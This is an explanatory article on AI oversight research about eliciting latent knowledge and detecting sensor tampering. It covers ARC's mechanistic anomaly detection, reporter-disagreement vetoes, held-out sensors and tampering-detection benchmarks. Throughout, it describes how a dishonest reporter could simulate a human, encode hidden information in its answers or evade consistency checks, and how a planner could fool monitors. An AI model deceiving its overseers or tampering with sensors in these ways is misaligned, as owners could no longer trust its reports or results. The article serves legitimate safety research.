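where *C* is a constant, the agent will never cause *E* on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. Each additional bit in the description doubles the value of *L* that this requires.

The history contains the agent's actions, observations and rewards, so the guarantee depends only partly on sensors. The guarantee can cover "the camera shows an empty pedestal", but not a theft that leaves no sign in the history. It can also cover actions that cause tampering, as in the earlier example of a plan that corrupts the camera's memory by repeatedly accessing one location. A short program could detect the repeated access even if the video looked normal. If *L* were large enough and no mentor had accessed the memory this way before, the agent would not be the first to do so.

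This protection doesn't depend on whether a human would find the action suspicious, but it also blocks useful actions that no mentor has tried. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this could prevent the agent from achieving more than its mentors can. The mentors must also be safe, and a mentor who relied on the camera could still be fooled. The exact agent is impossible to compute, so a practical version would have to approximate it. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions.

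## Triggers that do not rely on the simulated human's confidence

Complete tampering produces the same video as a safe plan, but the predictor has to represent the tampering to forecast that video. An owner could therefore look for signs of tampering without relying on the reporter's confidence. Researchers have suggested looking at how the predictor reaches its forecast, whether dissimilar reporters disagree, how answers change with the predictor's state, and what sensors not used in training show.

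### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposes to check whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the same reason as in training. This check, mechanistic anomaly detection, has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, in terms of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs.
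3. Run the predictor on a new plan. If it forecasts a diamond again, test whether the same explanation applies.
4. Withhold approval if it does not.

Suppose the predictor models the physics of the room. In training, the diamond keeps appearing on camera because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If a plan replaces the camera feed, the camera no longer records that light. In both cases, the predictor computes the same pixels in a different way, so the check can trigger even if no human would find anything suspicious in the plan or the video.

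The detectors described earlier flag plans or videos that look unfamiliar, while Christiano's check flags those that the predictor handles in an unfamiliar way. A strange plan can pass this check if the diamond appears on camera in the normal way, and a routine-looking plan can fail it.

#### Deciding which reasons to trust

A predictor may have many reasons to forecast a diamond, and it may give tampering a small probability even in training cases where none occurred. Christiano's rule therefore uses a small number *ε*, which the owner sets above the share of the forecast that comes from bad reasons. A set of reasons counts as plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the forecast in training. For a new plan, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the forecast *least* well. If even that set explains the forecast, the owner can approve the plan.

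The table applies this rule to plans that rely on a single reason. The shares are illustrative.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share in training | *ε* = 0.005% | *ε* = 0.02% | *ε* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| The lock holds | 19.89% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| An alarm scares off the robber | 0.1% | Approve | Approve | Block |
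| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.01% | Approve | Block | Block |
| A new kind of defence works | 0% | Block | Block | Block |

If *ε* is too small, a plausibly good set must include tampering, so the theft passes the test. If *ε* is too large, the method can leave out legitimate but rare reasons and block plans that rely on them. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable. The rule also needs reasons that behave like separate terms in a sum. If the method could sort individual cases into good and bad at will, the test would be meaningless.

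The bottom row is a more serious problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, a clever defence is as new to the predictor as tampering is, and the check may block both. The check would then resemble the wary human, who distrusts every unfamiliar plan. It would still be somewhat less restrictive, because the AI could use methods no human understands as long as the diamond produces the camera image in the usual way.

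Christiano suggested a repair that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, they agree because the diamond affects both. If a new defence keeps the diamond in place, the diamond still causes both readings in the usual way. A plan that tampers with the camera and the plate separately makes them agree for a new reason. The check would look for the earliest point that the two causal histories share and would not flag new events before it. A good replica might be harder to catch this way, because the replica alone would produce both readings. ARC mostly set the repair aside until it had a clearer account of explanations.

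Christiano also proposes small test problems whose answers researchers know. In one, two sensors each watch one cell in the Game of Life. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled between them. The method has to distinguish this from a case where two separate gliders happen to arrive 200 steps apart.

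#### Progress on explanations

Nobody can yet carry out the second step for a large predictor, because researchers lack an adequate definition of "explanation". Christiano does not expect anyone to *prove* that a complex predictor's weights lead it to predict that objects stay where they are. ARC has instead looked for a formal kind of approximate argument that gives a best estimate, which can be revised when someone points out a pattern the argument missed.

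This work now has a more measurable goal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) seeks methods that estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling would in about the same time. If sampling uses *n* inputs, the target is

expected squared error ≤ Var(output)/*n*.

The method is not allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. This should help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

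By the end of 2025, ARC had a method for a geometric problem about random half-spaces, and believed it had one for simple networks with random weights. It also had partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer was trained. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. These cases are all much simpler than a predictor that models a vault, a robber and a diamond.

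In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer describes anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that has mostly been set aside for now. He adds that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer also notes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it.

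In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates a roughly 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations could let developers define training objectives by the *causes* of what sensors show. But he says ARC has spent little time on this use of explanations recently, because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all.

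In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi questions where to draw the line between what an explanation may assume and what it must explain. Christiano acknowledged in a 2026 reply the risk that, under ARC's earlier approach, an explanation that could treat the value of a chess queen as a brute fact might treat "the model tells the truth" as one too. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the outside data as given.

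Matolcsi also worries about plans that build another AI system or hire people. The explanation "the helpers will achieve the goal we gave them" might fit an honest defence and a tampered camera equally well. Christiano replied that ARC's agenda cannot guarantee that every AI system built by an aligned AI will be aligned.

### Agreement among different kinds of reporter

Five copies of a human simulator all approve complete tampering because they make the same mistake as the human. A stricter rule would approve a plan only if every reporter that fits the training labels answered "safe". If the direct translator fits the labels, its "unsafe" answer would block the theft with the clean video.

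Let *F* be the set of reporters under consideration that fit every label. If *F* contains the direct translator *T*, then

if *f*(*z*) = safe for every *f* in *F*, then *T*(*z*) = safe.

This holds whether a plan comes from the training source or from a planner that has searched billions of alternatives, and it doesn't depend on calibration. A theft can pass only if the direct translator approves it, which means the predictor itself is wrong.

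The drawback of withholding approval when reporters disagree is that it leads to refusals. Suppose a vault door gives way after a fixed but unknown amount of drilling, and the reporters differ only in where they put the limit. In training, doors survived every attempt of up to 31 minutes and failed in every attempt of 33 minutes or more. All the reporters that fit these cases agree about a new attempt unless it lasts between 31 and 33 minutes.

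With *n* training cases, the chance that a new case from the same source falls into such a gap is at most 2/(*n* + 1), because it would have to be either the longest attempt that a door survived or the shortest that broke one. With 199 cases, the rule refuses at most 1% of new cases on average and never wrongly approves one. But if a planner proposes only plans that lead to 32 minutes of drilling, the rule refuses all of them, even if the door would hold every time.

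Realistic reporters can differ in many more ways. A large enough network can match all the labels and still classify any particular new plan as a theft, so if *F* includes every such network, the rule approves no new plans. The owner has to restrict *F*, perhaps to fairly simple reporters, while keeping the direct translator in it. But if the translator is more complex than a human simulator, the same restriction may admit a simulator with a few arbitrary exceptions added, each of which can block a good plan.

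Wrong labels make this worse. If the video fooled the human even once in training, the direct translator no longer fits every label and is excluded from *F*. The owner could admit reporters that miss a few labels, but this would also admit more reporters with arbitrary exceptions.

The Alignment Research Center examined a related proposal, which trains many reporters and selects those that agree with the rest. It objected that this can help only if some are already direct translators. If training prefers certain simulators, rewarding agreement also favors them most. A veto avoids this second problem, because one translator is enough to block a theft. ARC thinks getting even one translator into the group would achieve most of the benefit, but that is the difficult part.

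#### Hiding parts of the predictor

One way to get reporters that differ is to show each a different random selection of the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a plan. Some selections might contain what a direct translator needs but not what a human simulator needs. A reporter trained on such a selection could not simulate the human, so it might learn to translate.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor in which simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulator needs 10 particular activations and a translator needs 1,000 others. If each reporter sees a random 99.9% of all activations, about 37% of the selections contain everything the translator needs, but 99% of those also contain everything the simulator needs. The owner could hide more activations until only one selection in ten allowed simulation, but the chance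 that a selection allowed translation would then be 0.1¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Choosing the activations deliberately doesn't clearly help. If the owner fixes them in advance, they may not contain the relevant fact, because a predictor might store claims in a list whose order depends on what it detected first. If the reporter chooses them and is penalized for each one it reads, it may sometimes need fewer activations to predict what the human will believe than to determine what is true.

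Another approach compresses the predictor's state so that a reporter can answer questions from it but cannot reconstruct the video, the main input a human simulator needs. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor does the simulating and stores the human's resulting beliefs. The simplest version would have to list every possible world, and ARC isn't sure that a practical version exists. ARC says compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

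### Testing how the reporter's answers behave

In a contest in early 2022, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that overcame the counterexamples it had already listed, although it went on to describe further counterexamples. Most entries were methods for training a reporter, but they relied on differences between a direct translator and a human simulator that an owner might also use to raise an alarm.

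#### Answers that carry information

A reporter can earn a reward for varied answers by varying them at random, so many entrants proposed measuring whether the answers are useful instead. A second AI system would receive the answers and try to guess the predictor's activations, or perform a task such as defending the sensors. If that system had limited computing power, random answers should help it very little.

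A dishonest reporter could still pass information to the second system through its choice of words, or through a code in its answers to questions that humans can't settle. To counter this, designers could allow only short answers that are consistent with one another.

ARC's counterexample to this improved test is a reporter that describes an imaginary world consistent with the video and encodes information in the details the video leaves open, such as what is on the far side of the moon. Avoiding irrelevant questions doesn't remove the problem, because when tampering is complete, the video also leaves open whether any took place, and the reporter could use that answer to encode information too. ARC acknowledges that this counterexample requires a further pessimistic assumption, since such a code may be impractical to compute.

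#### Smooth answers and gradual training

A continuity test slightly changes the predictor's state and measures how much the reporter's answer changes. It could expose a human simulator that suddenly reports that the diamond is safe when tampering becomes slightly too fast for the camera to catch.

But a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the state but can mean that the diamond is gone. A direct translator should then change its answer abruptly. Even in a physical model, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC has found no definition of continuity that makes the direct translator reliably smoother than the human simulator.

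Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. For a very simple predictor, translation may be the easiest way to answer. Each later reporter would have to be a simple modification of the one before. A sudden switch to simulating a human should require a large modification, which training could penalise and an owner could notice.

The weakness is that a predictor may acquire a fundamentally new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking individual cells and later track gliders too. The new method may have little influence at first, but a direct translator needs a complete translation for it straight away. If adding a human simulator is easier, the reporter may translate facts the predictor stores in the old way and simulate the human for the rest.

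#### Changing the predictor's mind

Another proposal uses the reporter to test cause and effect. The system makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the answer "the diamond is there" into "the diamond is gone", then recomputes everything that follows from that change. A human judges whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A reporter connected to the predictor's representation of the diamond should pass, while one that reads only the final video should have more trouble passing.

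ARC describes a human simulator that passes the test by monitoring one part of the computation. The reporter answers as usual unless that part looks altered. If it does, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "pretend that the diamond is gone", and simulates a human reasoning about that situation. Writing the instruction may take a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the test would select the smaller change.

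Entrants also suggested training in realistic simulations, where designers know where the diamond is. ARC mainly worries that it may be very hard to build simulations varied and realistic enough for this to work. If the predictor also trains on real data, the reporter may translate honestly in simulations but not elsewhere.

These counterexamples show how each method could fail, but not that ordinary training would produce reporters with secret codes. An owner might reasonably use several of these tests together, but passing them would not prove that the reporter is a direct translator.

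### Sensors kept out of training

An owner could install an extra camera, have the predictor forecast its readings, and exclude them from both the human labels and the planner's score. The owner would then compare this forecast with those for the other cameras. If a plan replaces the main camera's feed but leaves the extra camera pointing at an empty pedestal, the forecasts conflict and the owner withholds approval.

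The planner gains nothing by fooling a sensor that doesn't affect its score, and if fooling the sensor takes any effort, the planner has a reason not to. Leaving a sensor out of the score can therefore achieve more than simply adding one.

The people who label the training data must not see the extra readings. Otherwise the problem of better simulators returns, and a plan would have to fool the extra camera as well to get a high score.

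A plan can also fool the extra sensor when the planner has no incentive to fool it. A screen far enough from two cameras may block both, and a good replica of the diamond looks right from every angle. Adding more cameras to the planner's score can encourage the use of a replica, because making one may become easier than faking ten feeds. A held-out sensor of a different kind, such as one that measures how well the gem conducts heat, is therefore more useful than another camera. It offers less protection if the robber knows about it, since the robber may want to deceive the owner regardless of what the planner's score rewards.

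Repeated use weakens the check. In the earlier example, a million proposals contained 100 plans for complete tampering, all of which scored higher than any real defence. Suppose the held-out sensor would expose 80 of them. If the planner's top choice is equally likely to be any of the 100, the check blocks it 80% of the time. But if the owner keeps trying the next plan on the list until one passes, that plan will be one of the 20 tampering plans that fool every sensor. An owner who keeps redesigning the system until the alarms stop runs a similar risk. Each alarm is therefore a reason to distrust the whole process that produced the plan.

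### Experiments on detecting tampering

The first experiments to use several sensors in this way appeared in 2023. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* provides four text datasets with several measurements per case. In the *trusted* cases, the measurements always match the truth. In the other cases, the measurements may all look good when the real outcome is bad, and the detector's training data doesn't label the cases where this happens.

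| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness and printed description | Programs built only from simple actions that cannot cause tampering |
| Generated stories | Did an AI reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Simply written stories with less varied plots |
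| Text properties | Did a text meet a certain condition? | Signs of three edits that the condition should trigger | Texts without edits that imitate those three |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Test results | Programs of at most four lines |

The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn those models into detectors, mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained one probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, which in the vault is a sign of partial tampering. They hoped the model would represent complete tampering in a similar way, so that a probe trained on failed attempts would also detect successful ones.

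Another probe learned to separate trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones, because faked results might look stranger than real ones. Another method removed the information about whether all the measurements looked good, then trained a probe on the trusted cases. Exclusion fine-tuning adjusted the whole model but left out some untrusted cases when training its overall answer.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results depended heavily on the dataset:

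- On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers.
- On the stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect. Some baselines scored well below 0.5, so they tended to prefer the fakes.
- On text properties, the same probe clearly beat the baselines but did not match a probe trained on the true answers.
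- On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

Part of the difference may come from how well the models can predict the measurements. Their AUROC for predicting whether every measurement would look good was 0.93 on the diamond programs and 0.91 on the stories, but only 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. The last two datasets also lack examples of failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, which the probe for disagreement needs.

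The benchmark is easier than the vault. Its cases were fixed, so no planner searched for tampering that the detectors would miss. The untrusted data also contained many successful fakes. Among the untrusted diamond programs, 10% were fakes. An owner who can tolerate some tampering could collect such data over time, but an owner with one diamond might lose it before collecting enough to train the detector.

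#### Reading activations

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of Christiano's idea. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a question came with one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with one of 16 others. They then trained detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, as examples of normal behaviour, and tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

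The best detector for each model averaged an AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. On questions where both ways of answering give the *same* answer, which are especially relevant to complete tampering, the scores were 0.926 and 0.806. A detector can therefore pick up a difference in a model's processing that doesn't appear in its answer.

That difference may not be the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues found that an earlier version with only two names was easier on most tasks, which supported their suspicion that detectors were recognising the names. Using more names reduced this problem but may not have removed it. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On tasks other than arithmetic, average scores for Llama were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

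The best detectors also saw the unlabelled test questions during training. Detectors that had to catch the faulty rule the first time it appeared, as an owner with one diamond would need, did modestly worse. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may help when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and tests.

We can roughly convert these AUROCs into detection rates by assuming that the detector's scores for normal and tampered cases follow bell curves of equal width, and that the owner accepts false alarms on 5% of normal cases. An AUROC of 0.936 then corresponds to catching about 69% of tampered cases, and 0.791 to catching about 31%. If a million proposals contain 100 plans for complete tampering, even the better detector misses about 31 of them. If the missed plans still score higher than every real defence, a planner that keeps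 searching for an approved plan will return one of them.

More recent evidence also suggests that access to activations does not always help. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for unexpected behaviour in language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents tried to predict the results of those edits, and agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcripts. Detecting tampering is a different task, and the predictor may know things that no transcript reveals. But the result is a good reason to compare any detector that reads activations with a simpler one that sees only the plan and the video.
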